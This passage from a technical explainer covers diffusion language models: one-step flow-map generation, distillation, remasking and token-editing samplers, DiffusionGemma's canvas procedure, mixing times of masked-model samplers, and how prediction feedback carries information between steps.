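A left-to-right model also defines a function from seeds to texts. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard sampling method that draws all the random numbers before generation starts. The random numbers for each position, together with the tokens before it, then determine the token there. In the example, the first position's numbers select "thank" or "many", and that word settles the second. A left-to-right model needs one pass per token to compute this function. A one-step model has to compute the same kind of function in a single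 pass, so it must work out inside the network how the first choice affects the second.

The standard masked model starts every generation from an identical row of masks, so without random draws afterwards it would always write the same text. A uniform-state model starts from random tokens, which could serve as a seed. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo et al., 2026) proves that no function from texts to texts can turn a given starting distribution into every possible target distribution. With a vocabulary of four words and two positions, for example, there are 16 equally likely starting texts, so a function can give "thank you" a probability of 9/16 or 10/16 but not exactly 0.6. With a realistic vocabulary, the available probabilities are so finely spaced that this hardly matters. Training is a bigger obstacle. *Categorical Flow Maps* (Roos, Davis et al., 2026) points out that a discrete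 model moves between states by random jumps, so the usual methods for learning shortcuts along a fixed path don't apply.

### From noise to text in one jump

Continuous diffusion models do have fixed paths. The one-step models of 2026 represent each token by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. During training, the program mixes a real text $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$,

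$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the network learns to predict the tokens from the mixture. To generate, the program starts from pure noise at t = 0 and moves the vectors a little way toward the predicted text. It then runs the network again on the result, and so on until t = 1, when it picks the largest entry at each position.

If "thank you" and "many thanks" are the only possible texts, the network's prediction is a single number, the probability p of "thank you" given the current vectors. This prediction pulls the first position toward "thank" and the second toward "you" with the same strength p. At t = 0 the vectors contain no information about the text, so p is 0.6 for every seed. Over the following steps, p moves toward 1 for some seeds and toward 0 for others, always for both positions together. The program adds no new noise along the way, so each seed leads to one text. *LangFlow*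 (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) samples without fresh noise because it would destroy the one-to-one mapping that one-step methods rely on.

Taking the whole distance in one ordinary step doesn't work. At t = 0 the network predicts 0.6 for "thank" and 0.6 for "you" whatever the seed, so the output is always "thank you". The same problem affects longer texts. In *Discrete Flow Maps*, Potaptchik, Yim and colleagues (2026) used a model trained for many small steps to generate short news texts in a single step. The output was so repetitive that another language model assigned it a perplexity of 2.05.

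A flow map is a network that learns the jumps themselves. Written $X_{s,t}$, it takes the vectors at time s and returns where the path will have brought them by time t. Its training enforces two conditions:

1. Very short jumps must agree with the direction that the many-step model predicts.
2. One long jump must end in the same place as two shorter ones, so that $X_{u,t}(X_{s,u}(x)) = X_{s,t}(x)$ for any time u between s and t.

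The first condition fits the network to the data, and the second extends what it has learned from short jumps to longer ones. After training, $X_{0,1}$ turns noise into text in a single pass.

Three papers applied this method to language in early 2026. They share the premise, described in *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026), that a better map to the endpoint makes fast generation possible. They differ mainly in training. Roos and colleagues train a flow map directly, using its own predictions as targets for the longer jumps. Lee and colleagues train a many-step model for a million updates, then distil it over another 100,000 updates by training a second model to reproduce its results in fewer steps. Potaptchik and colleagues also distil, and compare the second condition above with an alternative based on derivatives.

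Kim and colleagues take their paths from an autoregressive teacher model instead. They draw a straight line from each seed to the text that the teacher generates from it. They prove that lines from different seeds never cross, so a point partway along a line determines both the seed and the text. Earlier work tried to learn the function from seed to text without intermediate points, and its one-step output had a perplexity of 1,476.

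### How good one-step text is

The usual score is the samples' perplexity under another language model, here GPT-2 Large. Repetition lowers perplexity, so papers also report the entropy of the words within each sample, which is about 5.44 for real web text. The table gives perplexity, with entropy in brackets, for passages of 1,024 tokens. All the one-step models are small, with fewer than 200 million parameters.

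| Model | 1 step | 4 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 168.3 (5.17) | 111.3 (5.26) | 62.2 (5.33), before distillation |
| Potaptchik and colleagues, two-jump condition | 180.3 (4.91) | 122.3 (5.10) | 47.8 (4.97) |
| Kim and colleagues | 114.9 (5.07) | 99.7 (5.32) | 46.5 (5.59), autoregressive teacher |

One-step text has two to four times the perplexity of the many-step text it imitates, but it is far better than what discrete models produce in one step. Four distilled discrete models that Lee and colleagues compared had perplexities between 371 and 5,743, and the best of them had an entropy of only 3.92, a sign of heavy repetition. A sample from their own model includes the mostly grammatical clause "an independent team of top scientists could be sent on the more year", while one from a distilled masked model includes "orderber 82 treasury so such 12 new the".

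One-step training can also fail outright. Potaptchik and colleagues trained one version of their model with the derivative-based condition. It beat their other version at two and four steps, but its one-step web text had a perplexity of 5.3 and an entropy of 0.26, which means it repeated almost the same token throughout. Short news texts generated in one step by Roos and colleagues' model had a perplexity of about 270 and an entropy of 3.10, compared with 4.31 for real text. Roos and colleagues expect longer training and better tuning to help.

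Low perplexity can mean either good text or dull text, so *Gumbel Straight Flow* also uses a newer score, the gradient moment. It measures how differently a reference model's parameters would change if the model trained on generated text instead of real text, and it is zero when the two have the same distribution. The one-step model scores 0.94 and its autoregressive teacher scores 0.24.

The gap narrows when the prompt determines more of the output, as in translation. Kim and colleagues also trained their model to summarise BBC articles in one sentence and compared the results with reference summaries. The one-step model scored 29.5 on single-word overlap, and its teacher, which used 64 steps, scored 34.1. On overlap of adjacent word pairs, they scored 9.1 and 12.1. The one-step model reached 87 percent of the teacher's score for single words but only 75 percent for pairs, which suggests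 it still has more trouble fitting words together than choosing them.

The same paper shows how much the one-pass student relies on information from later positions. When Kim and colleagues restricted each position to information from itself and earlier positions, the student's perplexity rose from 114.9 to 211.0. In principle, the restricted student could still reproduce the teacher, because each of the teacher's tokens depends only on the random numbers for its own and earlier positions. The student has 12 layers and has to do in one pass what the teacher does in 1,024. A flow map can in principle capture every dependence in a single step, but *Continuous diffusion language models* notes that the limited capacity of real networks makes this difficult.

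### Distilling a discrete model

Discrete diffusion models can also use a seed if the program supplies one. *Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues, 2026) distils masked and uniform-state models with a method called D-MMD. The student still draws each token independently from its own list of probabilities, but the lists depend on random noise in the input, so the student can put nearly all the probability in each list on one token. For example, it can give "thank" and "you" probabilities close to 1 for 60 percent of noise inputs, and do the same with "many" and "thanks" for the rest.

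The student learns this from a comparison between the teacher, which is an ordinary diffusion model, and an auxiliary network that trains on the student's output. Suppose the student produces "thank thanks" too often. The training program hides the second word and has both networks predict it from "thank". The teacher gives "you" a probability of 1, but the auxiliary network gives 0.6 to "you" and 0.4 to "thanks". The student's training raises the probability of words that the teacher rates higher than the auxiliary network does, and lowers the others. The two networks agree only when the student's phrases have the same distribution as the teacher's.

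In an experiment with images, adding input noise to a masked student that generated small pictures in four steps reduced its error on a standard measure of image quality from 151 to 22.3. Adding noise did not noticeably help uniform-state students, probably because their random starting tokens already provide enough.

On web text, the masked student of Hoogeboom and colleagues had a gradient moment of 0.236 in 16 steps, compared with 0.275 for its teacher in 256 steps and 0.061 for an autoregressive model (lower is better). These scores can't be compared with those in *Gumbel Straight Flow*, which uses a different reference model. At four steps the student's score worsened to 0.820, and the paper reports no one-step results for text. D-MMD therefore reduces the number of times a discrete model has to read its own draft, but it hasn't yet been shown to produce good text without any such reading.

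### What a single pass escapes

A one-step model writes a passage without reading any earlier version of it, because none exists. A two-step flow map does read its own output, since its second step starts from vectors that the first one produced. In all three models in the table, moving from one step to four lowered the perplexity, so at present reading some intermediate output still helps.

A one-step model is never constrained by its own earlier choices, but it also can't revise what it writes. It finalizes every word at the same time, and no later pass can correct words that conflict with each other.

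Writing a passage in one step doesn't necessarily make it more trustworthy. A one-step student that perfectly imitated a left-to-right teacher would still answer the question about the bakery with "No" and an invented reason on three seeds in ten, as the teacher does. The student wouldn't have read its own "No" before giving the reason, because both come from the same pass.

Distillation also moves some of the self-conditioning from generation into training. The student in *Gumbel Straight Flow* learns from texts that its teacher sampled token by token, so if an early mistake led the teacher to make more, the student learns to reproduce them all. Flow maps also train on their own results, because the target for a long jump includes a second jump that starts where the network's first one ended.

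A model that writes in one step avoids reading its own output only within a single canvas, which was 128 or 1,024 tokens in these experiments. For longer texts, Potaptchik and colleagues describe writing block by block, as block diffusion models do. Even if each block took only one pass, the model would read its own output from the second block on.

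## Does being able to rewrite tokens change the answer?

Being able to rewrite tokens makes a model less bound by its early choices, but it doesn't stop self-conditioning, because the network computes every revision from its own draft. Models that write block by block also normally can't revise a block once it is complete.

### Predict, mask or keep

A sampler is the program that turns the network's probabilities into the next draft. At each position it can draw a token from the network's current prediction, put a mask there, or keep what is already there. Yu and colleagues describe samplers by how they mix these three operations, using a framework from *Discrete Flow Matching* (2024):

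$$\text{next symbol} \sim a \cdot (\text{prediction}) + b \cdot (\text{mask}) + c \cdot (\text{current symbol}), \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

The weights also have to keep the number of masks on schedule. If a share t of the positions holds masks now and a share s should hold masks after the step, then b + ct = s, because a mask in the new draft is either newly placed or left over. Many combinations satisfy this. These three all take a draft from 50 percent masks to 40 percent:

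| Sampler | a (predict) | b (mask) | c (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard masked diffusion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Light remasking | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Nothing kept | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the standard sampler, a written token has an 80 percent chance of being kept and a 20 percent chance of being predicted again. The new prediction is always the same token, because the standard formulation gives all the probability at that position to the token already there. When b is above zero, a written token can disappear.

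Yu and colleagues built a sampler with c = 0, called D3IM. At each step, the network predicts every position again, and the sampler keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the rest, so a token stays only if the network predicts it again. But the old token is part of the network's input, and LLaDA-8B usually repeats its own wrong tokens, so a wrong token can persist even though the sampler allows it to change.

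### Remasking

*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReMDM, the best-known sampler with b above zero, which is designed for existing masked diffusion models. On each step, it turns each written token back into a mask with a small probability σ, and it fills masks slightly faster to compensate. With σ = 0, it is the standard sampler. The expected share of masks at each moment stays the same as in training, so the network needs no retraining.

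Suppose a sentence can start with "They sell" or "She sells", and the program draws both words in one pass and gets "She sell". The standard sampler can't repair this. ReMDM may remask "sell", and on the next pass the network predicts "sells" based on "She". One version of ReMDM is more likely to remask tokens that had a low probability when the program drew them. Another writes most of the text without remasking, then repeatedly remasks and refills tokens while holding the share of masks constant, and finally fills the remaining gaps. Wang and colleagues report that the text keeps improving with more steps and comes close to that of an autoregressive model with the same architecture.

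Remasking a token doesn't remove its influence, because other tokens may already depend on it. Suppose the draft is "Anna ordered coffee and drank the coffee", and the program remasks the last word. Given "ordered coffee", the network assigns "coffee" a probability of 1 again. The same happens if the program remasks the first "coffee" instead. The sentence can switch to tea only if both words are blank at once. If the program remasks each word with probability 0.1 and refills it on the next step, both are blank about once in a hundred steps.

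### Editing a token or erasing it

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets a masked diffusion model replace one written token directly with another. The sampler fills a mask when the network's top candidate has a probability above one threshold, and it overwrites a written token when a different candidate has a probability above a second threshold. For a written token, c is therefore 1 until a different candidate passes the second threshold, and then a is 1. The training data includes texts with random wrong tokens that the network has to correct.

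The main benefit of rewriting tokens is speed, because the sampler can accept doubtful tokens early and replace them later. In its fast mode, the 100-billion-parameter model wrote 5.9 tokens per pass, compared with 3.1 for its predecessor, which couldn't edit. Their average benchmark scores were almost the same (72.3 and 72.4).

A model can edit a token only if it is confident in a replacement, and sometimes it isn't. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) gives the example "He felt very purple". The smaller version of LLaDA2.1 gives "purple" a probability of only 0.00002, but it splits the rest among many words, with "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11. With an editing threshold of 0.5, "purple" stays because no replacement is probable enough. Yao's sampler masks a suspect token instead, so it can remove a word before the model is confident in a better one.

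A mask also distorts predictions for the rest of the draft less than a wrong word does. In one of Yao's examples, the correct answer was 857. The editing sampler overwrote the correct "8" with "6", at a probability of 0.64, while the surrounding text was still incomplete. The remasking sampler blanked the "8" and restored it with a probability of 0.94 once the surrounding text had settled. To stop tokens from changing back and forth, Yao's sampler remasks each position only once by default. After that, the new token is permanent, as in standard masked diffusion.

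### When any token might be noise

Uniform-state diffusion doesn't need a special rule for revision, because any visible token might be noise. Let t be the share of tokens that the corruption process has replaced with random ones, V the size of the vocabulary, and q the probability that the rest of the text gives to the visible token. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the visible token is the original is

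$$\frac{q\,(1 - t + t/V)}{q\,(1-t) + t/V}.$$

This probability is always 1 in masked diffusion, but here it depends on how well the word fits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and half of the tokens replaced, "purple" at q = 0.00002 has a 0.5 probability of being the original word. With 90 percent replaced, the probability falls to 0.1, so the network would readily change the word.

If the draft instead answers the question about the bakery with a plausible word, such as "No", and that word has a probability of 0.3 given the rest of the text, the formula yields more than 0.999 at either noise level. A random draw from 50,000 tokens would be very unlikely to land on a word that fits so well. But the sampler drew "No" from the network's own prediction, which routinely produces words that fit. Even an ideal uniform-state network would therefore tend to keep its plausible guesses, although nothing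 in the sampler forces it to.

How much a uniform-state model revises also depends on the sampler. Deschenaux, Gulcehre and Sahoo (*The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II*, 2026) found that with the ordinary sampler, text quality stops improving after a certain number of steps. They extended ReMDM's idea to any kind of noise, so that some steps put fresh random tokens into the draft instead of masks. Quality then kept improving as they added steps.

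### How DiffusionGemma writes a canvas

DiffusionGemma's default sampler goes further and replaces most of an unsettled draft on every step. Google DeepMind describes the procedure as follows:

1. The program fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens drawn uniformly at random.
2. The network reads the prompt, any finished canvases, the current canvas and a summary of its own previous predictions (prediction feedback). It outputs probabilities for all 256 positions.
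3. The program sharpens these probabilities and draws a token for each position.
4. The program ranks the positions by entropy, from the most certain to the least, and accepts tokens in that order until the entropies of the accepted positions add up to more than 0.1.
5. The program puts fresh random tokens in all the other positions.
6. The cycle repeats until the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as on the previous step, or until 48 steps have passed.

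The finished text consists of the most probable token at each position on the last step. Runs average about 12 steps, fewer for code and more for ordinary prose.

The entropy budget guards against the clashes that occur when a program draws several tokens independently, because tokens that are nearly certain can't depend much on one another. The budget is so strict that if every position had one candidate with probability 0.99 and another with 0.01, the program would accept only two of the 256 tokens. A run of 12 steps is possible only because the network's predictions become far more certain than that at most positions.

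In terms of the three weights, this sampler has c = 0 and uses random tokens in place of masks. It never copies a token from one draft to the next. *One Block Ahead* (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) says that acceptance "binds for one step only". A token accepted on step 5 is input for step 6, but it stays in the draft only if the new prediction produces it again and it passes the entropy test again.

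In practice, accepted tokens rarely change. On a set of 164 programming problems, *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) compared the first token accepted at each position with the one in the finished block. Only 0.27 percent differed for DiffusionGemma, and 2.80 percent for the small version of LLaDA2.1. These figures can't show whether the first choices were good or whether the network kept them because it had read them. When the models in the same experiment drafted each block early, while the previous block was still changing, the shares rose to 1.98 and 4.29 percent. The models therefore revise more when the text before a token is unsettled.

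### How a chain of drafts can forget

Each draft depends on the previous draft and on new random numbers, so the process is a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. For DiffusionGemma, the state has to include the prediction feedback and the step number as well as the text, because they carry information about how far the refinement has advanced. Shen and colleagues point out that the tokens alone don't reveal this, since a uniform-state draft contains real words from the start.

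In a Markov chain, conditioning never stops, but the influence of early states can fade. Suppose a draft is a single word, "Yes" or "No". Each step turns "Yes" into "No" with probability 0.03 and "No" into "Yes" with probability 0.07. (These numbers are invented.) After n steps the probability of "Yes" is

$$0.7 + (y - 0.7) \times 0.9^{\,n},$$

where y is 1 if the first draft was "Yes" and 0 if it was "No". After 12 steps the first draft still matters a great deal, since the probability of "Yes" is 0.79 from one start and 0.50 from the other. After 48 steps the two figures are 0.702 and 0.696. By then the model has read its own output dozens of times, yet the result is almost independent of the first draw.

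A chain "mixes" when its state stops depending on its starting point in this way, and its mixing time is the number of steps this takes. If a revising sampler mixed within a run, the final word would still be a random draw, with a 30 percent chance of "No", but an unlucky early token would not affect it.

Unlike the sampler in this example, real samplers become less likely to change tokens as they run. The noise level falls, and DiffusionGemma also sharpens its probabilities by lowering a setting called temperature, which starts at 0.8 and would reach 0.4 near the 48th step. (A temperature of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged, and 0.4 turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.89.) An early choice that survives the noisy steps therefore becomes harder to change with each later step.

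### When mixing is slow

Most of what researchers know about mixing in language models comes from BERT, which fills in blanks. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho (2019) generated sentences by repeatedly masking one random position and drawing a new token for it. The sentences were fairly fluent. Human judges rated those from the smaller BERT 2.65 on a four-point scale, against 2.80 for a left-to-right model of similar size. But Wang and Cho warned that such samplers tend to get stuck around one kind of text, and recommended running several from different starting points.

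Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, worked out when this happens. For each position, they consider how far a change to one other token can shift the network's prediction there, and add this up over all the other tokens. Call the largest such total ρ. If ρ is below 1, a text of n tokens mixes within

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho}\left(\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

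single-token updates, where ε is the remaining distance from the long-run distribution. For 256 tokens, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 5,200 updates, or 20 per position. The two drinks in the sentence about Anna have ρ = 1, because changing one shifts the prediction for the other completely. The guarantee then fails, and a sampler that changes one word at a time never leaves the drink it started with.

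Low temperature also slows mixing. Suppose every word in a group of similar texts scores at least Δ higher than any replacement that would take the text out of the group. The chance of leaving on a given step is then at most $V e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where τ is the temperature, so cooling makes escape exponentially less likely. These results explain the pattern but predict actual mixing times poorly. For BERT, they guarantee fast mixing only at temperatures above about 10, while in experiments mixing went from slow to fast at around 1.5 to 2.

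Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains of 10,000 updates each at a temperature of 1 and found 17 traps, which lasted 671 updates on average. The longest lasted 4,950 updates and was a row of full stops, each with a probability of at least 0.997 given the others. Another chain spent about 8,000 updates on a sentence about ornamental guacamole served with boiled cigars. The words in a trap make each other probable, so even a poor word can survive because its neighbours rarely change. Outside such traps, the influence of the starting text did fade. A classifier's average "food" score for texts that started out about food fell from 0.83 to 0.04 over 10,000 updates.

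That experiment used texts of about 20 tokens, so each position had around 500 chances to change, while DiffusionGemma takes about 12 steps per canvas. The comparison is loose, because a diffusion model starts from pure noise and can change many positions at once, but it gives little reason to assume that a normal run is long enough to forget. DiffusionGemma can also get stuck repeating itself. Before the last stage of its training, the 48-step version often went from sound reasoning to repeating the same tokens, which made the network very certain and so triggered the stopping rule.

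Changing several words at once can help a chain escape, but it brings back the problem of independent draws. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* that samplers which draw positions independently can't efficiently sample even simple distributions whose parts depend strongly on one another. To change Anna's drinks safely, the program has to blank both, then refill them one at a time.

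Even a chain that mixes well may not converge to good text. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (2021) applied Wang and Cho's procedure to translation and found that the translations got worse the longer it ran. Adding a test that could reject each proposed change stopped the decline, but for open-ended text the test rejected most changes, so the chain again mixed slowly.

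One reason for the decline may be that BERT's predictions are inconsistent with one another. If they all came from one joint distribution, changing two words would shift the odds by the same total whichever word was changed first. Sana and colleagues checked this in five BERT-style models and found an average mismatch equivalent to a factor of about two in the odds. The chain still has a long-run distribution, and *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) notes that it converges to a proper joint distribution if the sampler visits positions in a fixed order. But that distribution arises from the repeated updates, and you can't tell what it looks like from the network's individual predictions.

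Whether BERT revises its tokens depends on the sampler. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) generated answers as in standard masked diffusion, filling in the most confident positions first and never remasking them. With a different sampler, the same network can keep every token open to revision.

### Revision stops at the end of the block

In block diffusion, each block depends on earlier blocks but not on later ones. When a block is finished, the program stores the network's internal results for it and reuses them for later blocks, which saves a great deal of computation. If a later step changed an old token, the program would have to recompute the stored results that depend on it.

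LLaDA2.1's blocks are typically 32 tokens long, while DiffusionGemma's canvases are 256. Google DeepMind describes the tokens of earlier canvases as "permanently frozen". A reply of 1,024 tokens fills four canvases, so while DiffusionGemma refines the last one, it reads 768 tokens that it wrote itself and can no longer change. If it answered "No" to the question about the bakery in the first canvas, it could change that answer only while refining that canvas. From the second canvas on, it would have to continue from the answer as written, as a left-to-right model does.

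Larger blocks would postpone this, but when Shen and colleagues doubled DiffusionGemma's canvas to 512 tokens, it wrote 41 percent fewer tokens per second and its accuracy fell. Some evidence suggests that blocks limit useful revision. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) trained a model to choose which tokens to revise, and the model did slightly worse when it had to work in blocks. The paper suggests that the block schedule left it fewer places to revise, but gives no figures for this comparison.

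Some samplers reopen finished blocks. *Beyond Block Boundaries* (2026) found that errors concentrate near the ends of blocks, where the model had to finalize tokens before generating the next block. Its sampler reopens two blocks at a time so the model can use later text to correct earlier text. A similar option in LLaDA2.1 raised the large model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7 but lowered its output from 5.8 to 5.1 tokens per pass. With a two-block window, a token stays open for one block longer, then becomes fixed context for the rest of the reply.

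## Why do diffusion models feed their own predictions back in on purpose?

Diffusion models feed their predictions back in because this improves their text without extra network passes during generation. It also lets one step influence the next even when the program keeps none of the tokens, so a model that can rewrite every token doesn't necessarily start afresh at each step.

### A second input

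Without feedback, a diffusion model discards each prediction after using it to update the draft. Dieleman explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that this seemed wasteful because consecutive predictions are often similar when the steps are small.

Prediction feedback keeps the old prediction as a second input. If D is the network, $x_k$ the draft at step k and $z_k$ the prediction from the step before, the sampling rule is

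$$z_{k+1} = D(x_k, z_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{update}(x_k, z_{k+1}), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The second input is blank on the first step. The update to the draft depends on the type of model. For example, when a continuous diffusion model goes from t = 0.5 to t = 0.6, it moves the draft a fifth of the remaining distance toward the new prediction.

The network also has to learn what to do with the second input. The training program corrupts a real text y into a draft x, as usual. For some examples it leaves the second input blank. For the others it runs the network once with a blank input, feeds the result back in, and trains the network on its second attempt. If the two cases are equally common, the loss is

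$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(D(x, 0),\, y\big)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(D(x, \mathrm{sg}[D(x, 0)]),\, y\big)\big],$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") tells the program to treat the first attempt as a fixed input, so the second term teaches the network to use a rough guess but not to produce a more useful one.

*Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation* (Strudel, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to apply the *Analog Bits* technique to text. The share of training examples with feedback varies. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it is a quarter. This adds about 8 percent to training compute, because those examples need one more forward pass and a normal training step takes roughly as much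 compute as three.

Training only approximates generation. In training, the fed-back prediction comes from the same draft the network is reading, whereas during generation it comes from the previous, noisier draft.

DiffusionGemma has a small module for the feedback, with 7.8 million of the model's 25.2 billion parameters. At each position, it averages the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the result through a small network:

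$$z = \mathrm{FFW}(\hat{p}\,E),$$

where $\hat p$ is the list of probabilities and E the table of token vectors. If a position has 0.6 for "thank" and 0.4 for "many", the module receives 0.6 times the vector for "thank" plus 0.4 times the vector for "many". The averaging takes some time, because it covers 262,000 vocabulary entries at 256 positions.

Google DeepMind presents the feedback partly as a remedy for clashes between words that the program draws in the same pass, but feedback alone can't resolve them. If the choice is between "thank you" and "many thanks", the next pass receives a 60 to 40 split for each word, but no information about which first word belongs with which second word. An accepted token or a random seed still has to settle the choice.

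### How much it helps

Strudel and colleagues scored their samples with a 70-billion-parameter autoregressive model. Feedback lowered the average loss per token from 5.66 to 4.57, or from about 290 to about 97 in perplexity, while the variety of words stayed almost the same. In a weaker version of the model, feedback changed the samples from barely grammatical to mostly well formed, though they still made little sense.

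In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains from feedback. They turned GPT-2 Medium, an older autoregressive model, into a masked diffusion model, then removed one component at a time and trained each version for 10,000 steps. Removing feedback raised perplexity at 50 percent masking from 69.0 to 214.0 and lowered the share of hidden tokens the model predicted correctly from 28.4 to 14.9 percent.

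These figures probably overstate how much feedback helps a fully trained model. When Yao and colleagues instead removed the input that indicates how much of the text is masked, perplexity rose almost exactly as much, to 214.8. Yet Ou and colleagues proved that a perfect masked model does not need that input. The main version of the model trained for 90,000 steps, so the networks in this test may not have trained long enough to learn to work without such inputs.

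The paper's explanation also only partly fits its data. It argues that feedback stands in for the neighbouring words hidden by masking, so it should matter most when many tokens are masked. The loss is larger at 50 percent masking than at 10 percent when measured in points of perplexity, but smaller in proportion. Perplexity triples at 50 percent masking and rises fivefold at 10 percent, from 18.2 to 92.9.

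The benefit of feedback appears smaller with longer training. Yang and colleagues trained a continuous diffusion model called RePlaid with and without feedback, and shortened the runs with feedback so that both had the same computing budget. To match an autoregressive model, RePlaid needed 20 times as much computation with feedback and 27 times as much without. In a separate test on web text, its perplexity after a million steps was 22.1 with feedback and 23.6 without.

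Whether feedback makes a model's predictions more accurate may depend on the type of model. Chen and colleagues tested their continuous model, LangFlow, and a masked diffusion model with and without feedback. Feedback improved both models' samples, as scored by another language model, but it improved predictions of real text only in LangFlow and made them worse in the masked model. Higher-scoring samples are therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities have improved. Chen and colleagues do not establish why the two models differ. The masked model's result is hard to reconcile with *PreDiff-LM*, where feedback greatly improved a masked model's predictions, although the short training in *PreDiff-LM* may account for some of the difference.

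### A loop inside each step

Diffusion sampling is normally stateless, meaning the next update depends only on the current canvas and the noise level. Dieleman points out that feedback adds state, because the update also depends on the old prediction, which isn't on the canvas. Two runs could have identical canvases at the same step and still continue differently, which many sampling methods assume can't happen. Dieleman suspects that feedback biases the model's distribution in ways that are hard to understand, but says nearly everyone working on continuous text diffusion uses it because the samples are so much better.

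*Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that makes the memory seem less important. In training, the network computes the fed-back prediction from the draft it is already reading, so the prediction contains no information about the original text that the draft lacks. A perfect network would therefore ignore it. A real network's first prediction is imperfect, and the network learns to improve it. If one round of improvement helps, more rounds on the same draft might help further, until the prediction reaches a fixed point, where feeding it back in returns the same prediction.

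For example, suppose the network is reading a draft reply about the bakery. If z is the fed-back probability of "yes", let the network's new probability be

$$D(z) = 0.56 + 0.2\,z.$$

In an invented example, repeated passes from a blank input, z = 0, give 0.56, 0.672, 0.694 and 0.699. From z = 1, they give 0.76, 0.712 and 0.702. Both sequences approach 0.7, and each pass cuts the remaining distance to a fifth, so the starting point soon has little effect.

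The full procedure would use two nested loops. The outer loop advances the draft, and at each step the inner loop repeats the prediction until it stops changing. Ordinary prediction feedback runs the inner loop only once per step, but starts it from the previous step's result. In the example, one pass from a blank input gives 0.56, while one pass from an earlier prediction of 0.69 gives 0.698. On this account, the memory is a shortcut for running the inner loop to the end. If the loop did run to the end, its result would depend only on the draft and the noise level, and sampling would be stateless again.

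Yoo and colleagues tested this on LangFlow and another continuous model, ELF. With one pass per step, starting from the old prediction gave better text than starting from a blank, but with 100 passes the two did equally well. They also trained a version of ELF to output the fixed point directly, with no feedback input, and it matched the original over 32 steps. A distilled version writes 1,024 tokens in one pass with a perplexity of 113.9. The one-step model of Kim and colleagues has about the same perplexity, but the distilled ELF's word entropy of 5.37 is closer to that of real text.

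The proof of convergence assumes that the network shrinks differences between the predictions it receives, as the factor 0.2 does in the example. Yoo and colleagues give reasons to expect this but don't prove it. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is better than the first attempt, because the upper limit it gives for the error at the fixed point is higher than the first attempt's error. Text quality did improve with more passes, but the experiments covered only two continuous models and one dataset.

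### What survives when the tokens don't

DiffusionGemma feeds its predictions for all 256 positions into the next step, including positions where the program has just inserted a random token.

Shen and colleagues measured how much progress the model carries forward this way. They had DiffusionGemma start on the next canvas while it was still refining the current one. Each pass then takes about 1.27 times as long, so starting early saves time overall only if it eliminates enough later passes. The table shows the results of varying what the next canvas kept from its early start.

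| Kept from the head start | Later passes saved per head-start pass | Change in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, feedback and noise level | 0.54 | +16.3% |
| Tokens only | 0.25 | −2.8% |
| Feedback only | 0.32 | +1.1% |
| Feedback only, with no tokens accepted during the head start | 0.32 | +1.2% |
| Tokens only, with feedback switched off during the head start | 0.02 | −19.9% |

When the program accepted no tokens, it filled the next canvas with new random tokens after every head-start pass, so only the feedback could carry progress from one pass to the next. The feedback still saved as much work as when the program did accept tokens. With feedback switched off, the head start was almost useless, and the model ran 19.9 percent slower than normal because of the longer passes, though its accuracy didn't fall. This model had learned to rely on feedback, so the slowdown doesn't show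 how fast a model trained without feedback would be.

With feedback, undoing an early choice may take more than blanking the words. Without feedback, Anna's drink can switch from coffee to tea if the program blanks both words at once. With feedback, the network might receive two blanks together with its last prediction, which gave "coffee" a probability near 1 in both slots. Training hardly covers this combination, because it pairs each draft with a prediction made from that same draft. The network might return to 0.5 for each drink or keep favouring coffee. To be sure of a fresh start, the program has to blank the feedback too.

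A fed-back prediction still constrains later passes less than a sampled token does. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the bakery. If the program samples "yes" and keeps it, the next pass reads a definite answer. If the program feeds back the probabilities instead, the input keeps the model's uncertainty and no random draw has influenced the result. The next pass then replaces the old prediction with a new one.

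The network also learns to interpret the feedback input differently from sampled tokens. It can mistake a "Yes" that it sampled itself for the answer of someone who knew the shop. But the feedback input only ever held the network's own guesses during training, which compared the result with the real text, so treating those guesses as independent evidence would have raised the loss. The argument of Yoo and colleagues implies that a perfect network that receives its own prediction of 0.7 should predict 0.7 again, so this input could pass the evidence test that a sampled token fails.

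Real samplers depart from that ideal. DiffusionGemma sharpens its probabilities before feeding them back, so the next pass receives a more confident prediction than the network made. Yoo and colleagues measured text quality, not whether repeated feedback leaves a correct probability unchanged.

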